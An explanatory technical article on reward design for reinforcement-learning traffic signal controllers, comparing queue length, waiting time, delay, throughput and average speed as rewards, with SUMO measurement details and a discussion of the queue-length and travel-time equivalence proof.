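# Reward design for traffic signal agents: delay, waiting time, throughput and queue length

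## What a traffic signal agent controls and what it is meant to achieve

A traffic signal agent is a computer program that decides which lights at a road junction are green. Engineers automated that decision long ago by writing rules. The agent instead learns its own rules through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers compute the reward from traffic measurements, such as the number of vehicles standing at the lights, so their choice of measurement largely determines what the agent ends up doing. Nearly all of this work takes place in simulation. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, by Wei, Zheng and colleagues, tabulates 21 representative methods, all of which ran in a traffic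 simulator.

### The junction

The example here is a junction where two roads cross, in a country that drives on the right. It has four arms, each with incoming lanes (the approach) and outgoing lanes. A driver on any approach can turn left, go straight on or turn right, and engineers call each of these paths a movement. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods*, treat right turns as allowed at any time, which leaves eight movements that need a signal: a left turn and a through movement from each arm.

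Many of those eight movements conflict with each other. A phase is a set of movements that do not conflict and that get green together. Eight pairs of movements can form a phase: the two opposing through movements on either road, the two opposing left turns on either road, or the left turn and through movement from any single arm. A junction rarely needs all eight pairs. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) simulates a real four-arm junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road that uses four phases in a fixed order: east–west through traffic, east–west left turns, north–south through traffic, and north–south left turns. One full pass through the phases is a cycle.

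Between phases, the signal shows yellow and then usually a short all-red interval, so that vehicles already in the junction can clear it before conflicting traffic starts. The first edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second, gives a formula for the length of this change based on approach speed, braking and the width of the junction. For traffic arriving at 30 miles an hour at a junction 70 feet wide, it gives 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 seconds of all-red. When the next green begins, the first drivers in the queue need a moment to start moving. The seconds around each change when no vehicle can use the junction are called lost time.

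Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) point out in *SCOOT*, their report on the British control system of that name, that lost time per cycle stays roughly the same however long the cycle is, so short cycles waste a larger share of the hour. A junction with four phases that loses 4 seconds at each change loses 16 seconds per cycle, which is 27 per cent of a 60-second cycle but only 13 per cent of a 120-second one. An agent that switches whenever a longer queue appears on the other road can easily lose a quarter of the day to these changes.

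A minimum and a maximum green time also limit the agent's choice. The minimum gives drivers time to react and, where pedestrians cross on the same green without a push button, gives them time to cross. FHWA reports that some engineers use as little as 2 seconds and others 15 or more. The maximum limits how long everyone on the conflicting movements waits, even when a detector breaks, which typically makes it report a vehicle that is not there. Designers usually impose these limits on the agent. In the Kuwait study, the agent could set each green between 15 and 60 seconds but could not change the 3-second yellow or the order of the phases, so it only had to learn how to divide green time.

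### One turn of the loop

In the simplest version, the agent chooses whether to keep the current phase or change to the next one. At each decision, the program receives a description of the traffic, called the state. In Alsaqabi's design, the state contains the number of halted vehicles in each lane and their accumulated waiting time, plus the current green phase and how long it has lasted. After the agent picks an action, the simulator moves the traffic forward, including any yellow and all-red periods the action triggers, and the program computes a reward from the result. The process then repeats from the new state.

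Besides keep-or-change, Wei and colleagues list three other action schemes in use: setting how long the current phase will last (the Kuwait scheme), setting each phase's share of a fixed cycle, and choosing any phase in any order. The last is the most flexible, but it loses a fixed order's guarantee that every movement gets a turn.

The agent does not maximise the next reward alone. Its target is the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

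G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current decision, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. This matters a lot at a traffic signal, because changing the lights nearly always makes traffic worse before making it better.

An invented example shows why. The reward is minus the number of standing vehicles, and the agent decides every ten seconds. The north–south road has green and is almost empty, while 14 vehicles stand on the east–west road. If the agent keeps the phase, the queue grows and the next three rewards are −15, −17 and −19. If it changes the phase, all traffic stops during the yellow and all-red, so the first reward is −18. The east–west queue then starts to move, and the next two rewards are −14 and −10. An agent with γ = 0 compares only −15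 with −18, so it keeps the green on the almost empty road. With γ = 0.9, the three-step sums are −45.7 for keeping and −38.7 for changing, so the agent changes the phase.

The agent cannot know future queues, so it has to estimate these sums from experience. Most of the methods that Wei and colleagues survey train a neural network that takes a state and outputs an estimated discounted sum for each possible action. During training the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another in case the estimate is wrong. Alsaqabi used a different family of algorithm, which adjusts the decision rule directly. Alsaqabi trained the rule on simulated 24-hour days and then froze it. Training used γ = 0.995, so a reward 100 decisions away still carried about 61 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

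### What older controllers optimise

A learned controller has to beat something, and in most experiments that something is an older method with an objective of its own.

Fixed-time control repeats a plan that an engineer has worked out in advance from average traffic. The textbook calculation is Webster's method. In the simplified form that Wei and colleagues derive, the cycle length is

C = N·L / (1 − V/S)

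where N is the number of phases, L the lost time per phase, V the summed hourly traffic in the busiest lane of each phase, and S the saturation flow, the highest rate at which a standing queue discharges on green. With four phases, 4 seconds lost at each, 1,320 vehicles an hour and a saturation flow of 1,800, the answer is 60 seconds. A shorter cycle cannot carry the traffic, so queues keep growing; a longer one makes the average driver wait more than necessary. Each phase then gets green in proportion to its busiest lane. If vehicles arrive at a steady rate, this plan minimises total travel time through the junction. They seldom do, and the counts behind the plan are often old. Hunt and colleagues found that in many towns the data were sparse and "many months or years out-of-date". For groups of junctions, engineers use programs such as TRANSYT to search for fixed timings that minimise total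 delay, stops or fuel use.

Vehicle actuation responds to traffic but does not explicitly optimise anything. Detectors in the road extend the green while vehicles keep arriving. The phase ends when the gap between vehicles exceeds a set number of seconds, which engineers call gapping out. If no such gap occurs and someone is waiting on a conflicting movement, the phase ends at its maximum green. One well-known weakness is that this rule will hold a green for a thin trickle of vehicles while a full queue waits elsewhere. Another is that a single maximum has to suit every hour and season.

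The Highways Agency's *All Purpose Trunk Roads MOVA System of Traffic Control at Signals* (1991) cites those two faults as the case for MOVA, a British controller for isolated junctions. In ordinary traffic, MOVA chooses green times to minimise delay and stops. Once any approach becomes oversaturated, meaning that more vehicles arrive than the junction can serve, it maximises capacity instead. A reward with one fixed formula has no equivalent of this switch. In field trials, MOVA reduced delay by an average of 13 per cent.

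SCOOT coordinates many junctions using three optimisers, each with a different target. The first sets green times to minimise the highest degree of saturation among the approaches to a junction. An approach's degree of saturation is its traffic as a fraction of the most it could carry. The second adjusts the offset, the lag between greens at neighbouring junctions, to minimise a "Performance Index". This index is the average sum of the queues, to which an engineer can add weighted terms for stops and for queues that threaten to block the junction upstream. The third lengthens or shortens the common cycle to hold the busiest junction near 90 per cent saturation. In street surveys in Glasgow and Coventry, Hunt and colleagues measured about 12 per cent less delay under SCOOT than under freshly optimised fixed-time plans, and they expected larger gains over outdated plans.

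SCATS, developed in Sydney, aims at balance. McCann, in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*, gives its working formula for degree of saturation:

DS = [g − (T − n·t)] / g

During a green of g seconds, n vehicles cross the detector with a total of T seconds of empty space between them. If each vehicle leaves t seconds of space when the lane runs at its best observed flow, then T − n·t seconds of green are wasted, and the degree of saturation is the share of the green that is not wasted. For example, if ten vehicles use a 30-second green and leave 16 seconds of space but need only 1 second each, 6 seconds are wasted and the approach is 80 per cent saturated. SCATS shifts green between competing approaches until their degrees of saturation are equal. The formula does not include delay, but FHWA describes degree of saturation as a surrogate for stops and delay in tools of this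 kind. Local policy also affects timing, since in Dublin only main-road approaches can lengthen the cycle.

Alsaqabi found that the learned controller cut the average time vehicles spent standing by 46 per cent against fixed-time control and by 34 per cent against a "vehicle-actuated" baseline. That second baseline sets the green in proportion to the queue, from 15 seconds up to 60 seconds at 50 vehicles, rather than ending it when a gap appears in the traffic. A city therefore cannot infer from the 34 per cent figure how the agent would compare with the gap-seeking controllers that many junctions already have, still less with MOVA or SCOOT.

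### The goal, and why travel time makes a poor reward

A city wants its signals to help people reach their destinations quickly, safely and without unreasonable waits. Research tends to start from a narrower goal. Wei and colleagues state the objective as safe and efficient movement of vehicles, then set safety aside on the ground that separating conflicting movements ensures it. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing & Operations Strategies* page takes a broader view, in which timing must address the needs of pedestrians and cyclists as well as drivers, and in some places those of buses, freight and emergency vehicles. Signal engineers have long been concerned about unreasonable waits, which are one reason for the maximum green. Hunt and colleagues also capped SCOOT's cycle, typically at 90 to 120 seconds, to avoid unduly long reds.

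The efficiency part of the goal is usually summarised as average travel time, measured from when a vehicle enters the road network to when it leaves. This is a good measure for judging a controller after it has run, since it is close to what travellers care about. Researchers generally do not use it as the agent's reward, however, for reasons that Wei and colleagues explain.

A trip's travel time is known only when the trip ends, which is too late for an agent that decides every five seconds and so makes 120 decisions during a ten-minute trip. Travel time also depends on many signals. If a driver passes eight junctions, a slow trip may be due to one badly timed red light at the third, but the total doesn't show which junction caused the delay. Things that no signal controls also affect travel time, such as a delivery van blocking a lane, rain, a cautious driver or a bus pulling out. An agent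 could in principle average out all these influences with enough experience, but a single decision changes a total of several hundred seconds by only a few, so learning from it is slow and unreliable.

So designers instead reward the agent for something they can measure at the junction within seconds of each decision. This measure is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a program optimises in place of people's actual goal. For queue length, for example, a camera counts the vehicles standing on the approaches, and the agent's reward is minus that count. This is a reasonable proxy because a stationary vehicle isn't getting anyone to their destination. But the count is the same for ten drivers who stopped five seconds ago as for ten who have been waiting for four minutes.

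## How queue length, waiting time, delay and throughput are measured

A controller on the street can measure traffic only through its sensors. The traditional sensor is the induction loop, a coil of wire under the road surface that detects the metal of a vehicle above it. Wei and colleagues point out that a loop responds only when a vehicle passes over it, and that many junctions have no loops or badly maintained ones. A camera covers a stretch of road, so software can count the vehicles standing in each lane and estimate each vehicle's position and speed. Connected vehicles and phones running navigation apps report position and speed directly, but only for the drivers who have them. If one vehicle in ten reports its position, a queue of eight contains no reporting vehicle 43 per cent of the time.

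None of this applies in a simulator, because the program can read the exact speed and position of every vehicle at every step. An agent needs its reward only while it is learning, so a designer who trains an agent in simulation and then freezes it, as Alsaqabi did, can use a measure that no sensor at the real junction supplies. The sensors start to matter if the agent will keep learning in real traffic, or if the city wants to check that the reward on the street matches the reward in training.

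Much of the research runs in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, so many published results depend on SUMO's definitions.

### Queue length

The queue length at a junction is a count over all the incoming lanes:

Q = number of vehicles with speed below v₀

The reward is −Q. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) compares it with other rewards on a simulated four-arm junction in Greater Manchester.

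The count depends on the threshold v₀, which researchers set differently. Wei and colleagues found that some studies count a vehicle as waiting below 0.1 metres per second, while others require its position not to change at all. SUMO has two thresholds. SUMO's *Lane Value Retrieval* gives 0.1 metres per second for the number of halted vehicles in a lane. SUMO's *Lanearea Detectors (E2)* describes a simulated detector that stands in for a camera and, by default, counts a vehicle as halted once it has been slower than 5 kilometres an hour (1.39 metres per second) for one second. The detector's queue therefore includes a car creeping forward at 1 metre per second, but the lane's count does not.

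The area detector also reports the queue in metres, including the gaps between vehicles. Metres are more useful than a vehicle count for judging whether a queue will reach back to the previous junction, since ten lorries take up far more road than ten cars.

A camera can count queued vehicles directly, but only within its range. If a standing car takes up 7.5 metres, a camera covering 100 metres of lane can count at most 13 cars, so it gives the same reading for a queue of 13 as for a queue of 30. Induction loops give only an estimate, though Cabrejas Egea and colleagues consider them sufficient for a queue reward. One method counts the vehicles that cross a loop at the start of the approach and subtracts those that cross a second loop at the stop line. The result includes vehicles that are still moving, and errors accumulate. If the first loop misses one vehicle in a hundred on an approach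 that carries 600 an hour, the estimate is six vehicles short after an hour, unless the program resets it whenever the queue clears.

### Waiting time

Total waiting time adds up a clock for each vehicle on the incoming lanes:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here wᵢ is the time vehicle i has spent standing, and the reward is −W. The difficulty is deciding when to start counting wᵢ and when to reset it to zero.

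A program can read two measures of a vehicle's waiting time while a SUMO simulation runs. SUMO's *Command 0xa4* defines "waiting time" as the number of consecutive seconds the vehicle has been standing, so it resets to zero whenever the vehicle moves. "Accumulated waiting time" is the total time the vehicle has stood within a recent window, which is 100 seconds by default. If a car stands for 30 seconds, creeps forward for one second, then stands for another 30, its waiting time is 30 seconds and its accumulated waiting time is 60 seconds.

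The accumulated clock can also understate long waits, because it covers only the last 100 seconds. Suppose a car stands through a 90-second red, creeps forward for 20 seconds without getting through, and stands through another 90-second red. It has waited 180 seconds, but both clocks read 90. The ordinary clock reset when the car moved, and the accumulated clock covers only the second red and ten seconds of creeping. If a car stands for four minutes without moving, the ordinary clock reads 240 seconds and the accumulated clock stops at 100.

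Erdmann (2022), in *How to calculate the sojourn time of à vehicle on a lane*, a reply on SUMO's mailing list, advises anyone using the ordinary waiting clock to keep a separate record if a vehicle waits for more than one cycle. Erdmann's *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues* (2022) concerns a user who tried to get total waiting time from the accumulated clock. The result was sometimes lower than the waiting time in SUMO's record of the finished trip, because the accumulated clock only covers a 100-second window. SUMO's *TripInfo* says the trip record counts every second a vehicle spends at or below 0.1 metres per second, except during scheduled stops. This is closest to what a driver would call waiting time, but SUMO writes the record only when the vehicle arrives, which is too late to use it in a reward.

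Other definitions are in use as well. Wei and colleagues found studies that start the clock when a vehicle enters the road network. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues count only the waiting since the agent's last decision. Suppose the car in the first example drove for 20 seconds before it first stopped, and the agent decides every 5 seconds. At the end of the second stop, its waiting time is 5, 30, 60 or 81 seconds, depending on the definition. (The last figure assumes that a clock started at entry keeps running while the car moves.)

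Counting only the waiting time since the last decision has no advantage over queue length for a designer who wants to favour drivers who have already waited a long time. At the Manchester junction, the agent could extend a green by 0.6 seconds at a time. Each vehicle that stands throughout such an extension adds 0.6 seconds to the count, whether it arrived just now or three minutes ago, so the reward is −0.6 times the queue length.

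Measuring waiting time also requires more capable sensors. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues note that the equipment must recognise individual vehicles, since the software has to follow each one from frame to frame. If a lorry hides a car and the software then treats the car as a new arrival, its recorded wait restarts from zero. Connected vehicles can time their own stops accurately, but they give no information about unconnected vehicles. Induction loops cannot measure individual waits because they cannot tell one vehicle from another.

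### Delay

Consider a car crawling at 1 metre per second on a road with a limit of 13.9 metres per second (50 kilometres an hour). By the 0.1 threshold it is not in the queue and has no waiting time, yet its driver is losing nearly as much time as if the car stood still. Delay includes this loss. For a whole trip, Wei and colleagues define it as

delay = travel time − distance / speed limit

Programs can also add up the loss step by step during the trip. Behrisch (2019), in *Regarding Time Loss in Tripinfo*, gives SUMO's formula for one step:

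time lost = δ · (1 − v / v_max)

where δ is the length of the step in seconds, v the vehicle's speed and v_max the speed it could be doing. The crawling car loses 1 − 1/13.9, or about 0.93 seconds, every second. In a minute it loses 55.7 seconds. The whole-trip formula gives the same answer: the car has covered 60 metres, which would have taken 4.3 seconds at the limit, and 60 − 4.3 is 55.7. For a reward, Cabrejas Egea and colleagues sum the step-by-step loss over all vehicles upstream of the junction since the last decision, and put a minus sign in front.

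A standing vehicle loses a full second every second, so delay includes all of its waiting time. Delay also includes the seconds a driver loses while braking for a red light and getting back up to speed. FHWA adds up these components (slowing, standing and accelerating) under the name control delay, and gives a way to calculate the total from two points on the road:

D = (t₃ − t₁) − (d₃ − d₁) / V

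The vehicle passes position d₁ at time t₁, before the signal affects it, and position d₃ at time t₃, after it has returned to its normal speed, V. For example, a car with a normal speed of 13.9 metres per second would cover 200 metres in 14.4 seconds. If it takes 51 seconds, its control delay is 36.6 seconds. If it was stationary for 30 of those seconds, it lost the other 6.6 to braking and accelerating, which waiting time does not include.

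The formula needs a reference speed. Wei and colleagues use the speed limit. *The definition of time loss in tripinfo output* (2020) explains that SUMO multiplies the limit by a factor for the individual driver, then uses the result or the vehicle's top speed, whichever is lower. If a driver habitually keeps to 90 per cent of the limit, the speed-limit definition records a tenth of a second lost every second on an open road, while SUMO's records none. SUMO's definition is a fairer measure of the signal's effect, because the signal did not cause the driver's caution, but outside a simulator nobody knows each driver's preferred speed.

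Delay can also miss some vehicles. When an approach is full, SUMO holds new arrivals outside the simulated network until there is room. It records that time as departure delay, separate from time loss, so Erdmann suggests adding the two. Otherwise, once a queue reaches the edge of the simulated map, further arrivals do not raise the measured queue, waiting time or delay. By default, SUMO's trip records also omit vehicles that have not arrived when the simulation ends, which after an oversaturated run can include many of those the controller served worst.

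Some researchers define delay differently. Pan (2023), in *Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning*, defines a lane's delay as 1 − (average speed / speed limit). This is a fraction rather than a time, and it is the same for one crawling car as for twenty at the same average speed. Pan counts a vehicle as queued only when its speed is exactly zero, but as waiting when its speed is below 0.1 metres per second, so a car moving at 0.05 metres per second is waiting but not queued.

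True delay is the hardest of these measures to obtain on the street. A camera has to track every vehicle's speed from before the driver starts to brake, which may be far upstream when the queue is long. A connected vehicle can report its own delay in full, but a loop detector can at best measure speed at one point.

### Throughput and average speed

Throughput is the easiest to measure because it needs only a working loop detector at the stop line of each lane. It is the number of vehicles that clear the junction between one decision and the next, and the reward is that number, with no minus sign. Throughput also has two definitions, since Wei and colleagues use the term both for vehicles that pass a junction and for vehicles that complete their trips. A car that crosses eight junctions counts eight times under the first definition and once under the second.

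SUMO's area detector counts the vehicles that have left its area, including those that changed lane, parked or "teleported", which is SUMO's term for removing a stuck vehicle from traffic and placing it elsewhere. A program that uses this count as throughput therefore includes vehicles that never crossed the junction. Even an accurate throughput figure leaves out the vehicles still waiting.

Average speed is usually a fraction of the speed limit:

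S = (1/n) · (v₁/v_max + v₂/v_max + … + vₙ/v_max)

where n is the number of vehicles near the junction. The reward is S, which runs from 0 when everyone is standing to 1 when everyone is driving at the limit. It is closely related to delay: if all vehicles have the same v_max, together they lose n · (1 − S) seconds every second. Dividing by n removes the number of people affected. Two cars at half speed and forty cars at half speed both give S = 0.5, though the two lose 1 vehicle-second each second and the forty lose 20. With no vehicles at all the formula has no value, and software has to fill one in. SUMO-RL's *Traffic Signal*, part of the documentation for a package that connects SUMO to reinforcement learning programs, gives 1.0 for an empty junction, the best possible score.

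The type of sensor also affects the measurement. Suppose one car drives along a 100-metre stretch at 10 metres per second and another at 2. An induction loop records each car once, giving an average speed of 6 metres per second. A detector that covers the whole stretch records the first car for 10 seconds and the second for 50, so its average, weighted by time, is 3.3. SUMO's documentation warns of this difference between its area detector and its induction loops. If a designer trains an agent with one type of sensor and a city installs the other, the agent will receive higher or lower speed readings for the same traffic than it did in training.

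Designers often transform a measure before they use it. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues also test the square of the total queue, which makes the penalty for 20 standing vehicles four times the penalty for 10. They square the total rather than each lane's queue, so ten vehicles on one road receive the same penalty as five on each of two roads. They divide waiting time and delay by an estimate of demand to adjust the penalty for the difficulty of the task. They also test difference rewards, which score the change in a measure since the last decision.

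### What common software rewards by default

SUMO-RL's *Sumo Environment* lists one of these difference rewards, the change in waiting time, as the default, with 5 seconds between decisions. SUMO-RL also lengthens the period over which SUMO accumulates waiting time from 100 seconds to 1,000. This is sensible, since few drivers at a working signal stand for more than a quarter of an hour, but two studies that both report "accumulated waiting time" from SUMO may differ tenfold in how far back they count. SUMO-RL's *Reward* calls the same default the change in cumulative vehicle "delay", but defines delay as the sum of the waiting times of all approaching vehicles, so a car crawling at 1 metre per second adds nothing to it.

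OpenEnv, a framework of ready-made environments for training agents, includes a version of SUMO-RL with the same default. Its 2026 documentation, OpenEnv's *SUMO-RL Environment*, uses the more accurate name and gives the formula:

reward = −(total waiting time now − total waiting time at the previous decision)

If total waiting time rises from 200 to 230 vehicle-seconds, the reward is −30. Users can instead base the reward on average speed, queue length or pressure, which compares traffic on the lanes entering a junction with traffic on the lanes leaving it. The documented settings include the reward and the time between decisions, but not the period over which waiting time is counted.

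Other defaults also affect what an agent learns from the reward. SUMO-RL uses 2 seconds of yellow and does not support an all-red interval, whereas FHWA's example junction needs 5.2 seconds of yellow and all-red combined. Changing phase therefore takes less time in training than it would on the street, so an agent can learn to switch too readily. SUMO-RL also does not enforce a maximum green time unless the user turns this on, so by default only the reward discourages the agent from holding one road on red indefinitely.

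| Measure | Unit | Sensor that can supply it | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | Vehicles, or metres of road | Camera; loops, as an estimate | How long each vehicle has stood; vehicles above the speed threshold or beyond the sensor's range |
| Waiting time | Vehicle-seconds | Camera that tracks individual vehicles; connected vehicles for their own stops | Time lost while crawling, braking and accelerating; earlier stops, if the clock resets |
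| Delay | Vehicle-seconds | Camera that tracks speeds along the whole approach; connected vehicles for their own trips | Vehicles held outside the measured area; how unevenly drivers share the total |
| Throughput | Vehicles per interval | Loop at the stop line; camera | Every vehicle that has not yet crossed, and how long it has waited |
| Average speed | Fraction of the speed limit | Camera; connected vehicles as a sample; loop at one point only | How many vehicles the average covers |

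## When minimising queue length also minimises travel time

A waiting driver adds one to the queue count at every time step, so the counts summed over time reflect how long drivers have waited, even though a single count does not. In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) used this to prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that minimises queue length also minimises average travel time. They wanted an alternative to rewards that combine several measures using hand-tuned weights, because maximising such a sum is not guaranteed to shorten trips.

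### The argument with four cars

The proof follows a fixed set of N vehicles from the moment the first arrives until the last has passed the junction. In any given second, each vehicle is either standing, which scores 1, or not standing, which scores 0. Suppose there are four cars:

| Car | Seconds in which it stands | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| B | 3 to 7 | 5 |
| C | 4 to 8 | 5 |
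| D | 9 to 10 | 2 |

The cars' waiting times add up to 18 seconds. The queue length in each second is 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, which also adds up to 18. The totals must agree because each second that a car waits adds one to both.

Average travel time is then

T = W/N + l/μ

where W is the total waiting, l the length of the road and μ the speed of a vehicle that nothing holds up. If the drive takes 20 seconds without stopping, the average here is 18/4 + 20, or 24.5 seconds. The signal cannot change N, l or μ, so it can shorten the average trip only by reducing W. An agent whose reward each second is minus the queue length collects −18 in total, and any timing that improves on −18 also improves on 24.5 seconds.

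Zheng and colleagues call the two quantities proportional, which is slightly too strong because of the constant. Halving the summed queue to 9 would reduce average travel time to 22.25 seconds, not to half its original value.

A reward based on accumulated waiting time does not add up the same way. If the agent receives minus everyone's accumulated waiting time each second, car A adds 1 to the penalty in its first second of waiting, 2 in its second and so on, for a total of 21 rather than 6. That reward penalises long waits disproportionately. A city may want this, but it is a different goal from minimising average travel time.

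### Little's law

In queueing theory, this relationship is Little's law: the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each spends there. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof for a finite period that starts and ends with an empty system, and explains it by the same double counting: "An item in queue is also waiting." In the example, the average queue over ten seconds is 1.8 cars and 0.4 cars arrive per second, so the average wait is 1.8/0.4, or 4.5 seconds.

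Little's proof does not require steady arrivals, so the link between queue length and travel time holds through a rush hour, even though Zheng and colleagues present their theory for steady traffic. The proof also holds for any order of service, so a short average queue does not rule out a long wait for one driver. One driver waiting 180 seconds adds as much to the total waiting time as 18 drivers waiting 10 seconds each.

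*Platoons of connected vehicles can double throughput in urban roads* (2015) calculates that if demand and saturation flow both double, the average queue doubles but average delay stays the same. A shorter queue is therefore evidence of shorter waits only when the controllers being compared face the same traffic.

A reviewer can also use Little's law to check published results. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports an average queue of 13.6 vehicles both for an agent rewarded on queue length and for one rewarded on the change in waiting time. But it reports their mean waiting times as 9.3 and 4.4 seconds. Unless one agent served about twice as many vehicles as the other, these figures cannot both be the average total time a vehicle spent stopped. A waiting-time counter that resets whenever a vehicle moves could produce this gap.

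### Why the sum is safer than the average

In the published proof, Zheng and colleagues divide the summed queue by τ, the time at which the last vehicle clears the junction, and mistakenly treat τ as a constant. It depends on the signal timings. Suppose a worse controller holds car D for ten more seconds and treats the others as before. Total waiting rises from 18 to 28 seconds and average travel time from 24.5 to 27. But τ also rises, from 10 to 20 seconds, so the worse controller has the shorter average queue, 1.4 instead of 1.8.

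The agent itself avoids this problem because it sums its rewards without dividing by τ. Dividing by a fixed length of time is also harmless. *Stochastic Flow Models with Delays and Applications to Multi-Intersection Traffic Light Control* (2017) averages weighted queues over a fixed interval, though it warns that a small average can hide very long queues at peak times.

### What the proof requires

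Every vehicle has to get through before the counting stops. Simulated training often ends at a fixed time instead, and waiting after that time doesn't affect the agent's reward. If the four-car example stopped after five seconds, the summed queue would be 10, although cars A, B and C go on to wait 16 seconds between them. Little gives a version of his law for periods that begin or end with a queue, but its "average wait" covers only time inside the period. *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* shows how to estimate and remove the resulting bias. The bias matters most at oversaturated junctions, where the leftover queue can be large.

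The proof also sets the discount factor γ to 1, so that a second of waiting counts equally whenever it occurs. Agents are usually trained with a lower value. With γ = 0.9 and a decision every five seconds, a second of waiting one minute from now counts 28 per cent as much as one now. This discounting biases the agent against changing phase.

*HumanLight* (2023) measured the effect of γ on three junctions in a row under heavy traffic, using a reward based on pressure counted in people rather than on queue length. With γ = 0, the agent changed phase 56 times an hour and average vehicle delay was 92.6 seconds. With γ = 0.6, it changed phase 122 times an hour and delay fell to 61.1 seconds. Raising γ to 0.9 did not reduce delay further. It was 65.4 seconds, a difference well within the variation in the results. The proof establishes what an agent should maximise, but with γ close to 1 the agent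 must also learn to estimate rewards much further ahead, which is harder.

Some researchers avoid discounting. *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings* (2020) maximises the long-run average reward instead because, it argues, signal control has no natural end. *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (2014) had already tried both discounted and average rewards, aiming to minimise delay by minimising the number of vehicles in the system.

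The equivalence also assumes that vehicles lose time only while standing, but drivers also lose time braking and accelerating, which a queue reward misses. One remedy is to count every vehicle on the approach, moving or not. Little's law then gives the exact average time on the approach, including slow driving.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DenseLight*, propose a different remedy. They penalise the gap between the distance each vehicle could have covered at full speed and the distance it did cover:

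gap = v_max · (time on the road) − distance driven

A vehicle's route fixes the distance, so reducing the total distance gap reduces total travel time. Apart from the factor v_max, the gap is the time loss that SUMO computes at each step. Lin and colleagues trained the same agent with different rewards on seven traffic datasets from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. On five of them, travel times under the queue reward and the distance-gap reward differed by less than 2 per cent. On the other two, the distance-gap reward gave travel times about 6 per cent shorter: 277 seconds against 293 in Hangzhou with strongly fluctuating traffic, and 963 against 1,026 on a network of 196 New York junctions. Leaving slow driving out of the reward therefore made little difference to travel time in most of these tests.

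The same experiment shows that a reward can be equivalent to travel time and still be hard to learn from. Lin and colleagues also tested a reward based on the time vehicles spent at each junction between decisions, which they prove is also equivalent to travel time. On the New York network, this reward gave a travel time of 1,056 seconds, slightly worse than the queue-length reward did. Decisions were 15 seconds apart, and a vehicle that stayed on the approach for the whole interval added 15 seconds to the total whether it was driving freely or standing still. The reward therefore gave little immediate information about whether the last decision had helped. A reward that counts all vehicles on the approach has the same weakness.

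The proof adds up the queue every second, so how often the program counts the queue also matters. If an agent decides every 15 seconds and the program counts the queue only at those moments, the reward leaves out any queue that forms and clears in between.

Finally, the sensors have to cover the whole queue. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues define their queue reward as a sum over lane sensors. Once a queue extends beyond a sensor's range, an agent could keep that lane on red without reducing its reward further, while actual waiting time continued to rise.

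### The 2019 experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea with an agent called LIT. It observes the number of vehicles in each lane and the current phase, then either keeps that phase or moves to the next in a fixed order. Their main comparison of rewards used a four-arm junction simulated in SUMO, with vehicles arriving at a uniform rate of 550 per lane per hour. They defined travel time as the average time a vehicle spends on the approach.

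| Reward, each measure with a minus sign | Average travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Queue length | 31.66 |
| Number of vehicles | 33.21 |
| Number of vehicles and queue length | 33.46 |
| Average waiting time and queue length | 34.85 |
| Average waiting time | 37.32 |
| Delay and queue length | 40.02 |
| Delay | 105.57 |

Queue length did best, as the theory predicts, but the result for delay is puzzling because delay in the usual sense should track travel time at least as closely as queue length does. Zheng and colleagues do not say how they calculated delay. If they used a definition like Pan's, which ignores the number of vehicles, that might explain the poor result. The result of 105.57 seconds is therefore weak evidence against delay as a measure.

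Zheng and colleagues chose the weights in the mixed rewards by cross-validation, keeping the values that worked best. A mixture that gives the other measure a weight of zero is the same as the queue reward, so a perfect search would never do worse than that reward's 31.66. All three mixtures did worse, which suggests that the search was imperfect or that training runs differed by chance. The paper omits the number of runs and the spread of results, so a gap as small as that between 31.66 and 33.21 may be due to chance.

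On the same uniform traffic, LIT almost matched a plan calculated with Webster's formula, which is optimal under those conditions. Zheng and colleagues then simulated recorded traffic from two unnamed Chinese cities and Los Angeles, and compared LIT with IntelliLight, an earlier agent whose reward is a weighted sum of several measures. Travel time was between 12 and 53 per cent lower with LIT at all 12 junctions. It was also lower on three small networks, at 275 seconds against IntelliLight's 366 in the first city, 399 against 434 in the second, and 127 against 375 in Los Angeles.

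These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because IntelliLight also observes a more complicated state, which can make a large difference on its own. When Zheng and colleagues kept the queue reward but added an image of the junction to LIT's state, travel time on uniform traffic rose from 31.66 to 38.27 seconds. That increase was larger than the change in travel time from using average waiting time instead of queue length as the reward.

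Zheng and colleagues also trained an agent on one day's traffic and ran it on the next day's. They compared two versions with the same reward, one frozen after training and one that continued to learn. When traffic rose abruptly at about 7 p.m. on the second day, the frozen version ended up with a traffic jam, while the other kept travel times low.

### How later researchers used the result

Some later accounts omit these conditions. Wei and colleagues, whose survey shares several authors with the proof, state that minimising queue length is equivalent to minimising total travel time. In *Back to Basics*, Kanis, Samson and colleagues (2021) more cautiously describe the relationship as approximately proportional and note that it ignores changes in speed. They use the queue reward for their own agent, which can choose phases in any order. Their preferred version makes no decisions during the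 five seconds of yellow, but its reward includes the queue in each of those seconds, so the waiting during yellow is still counted.

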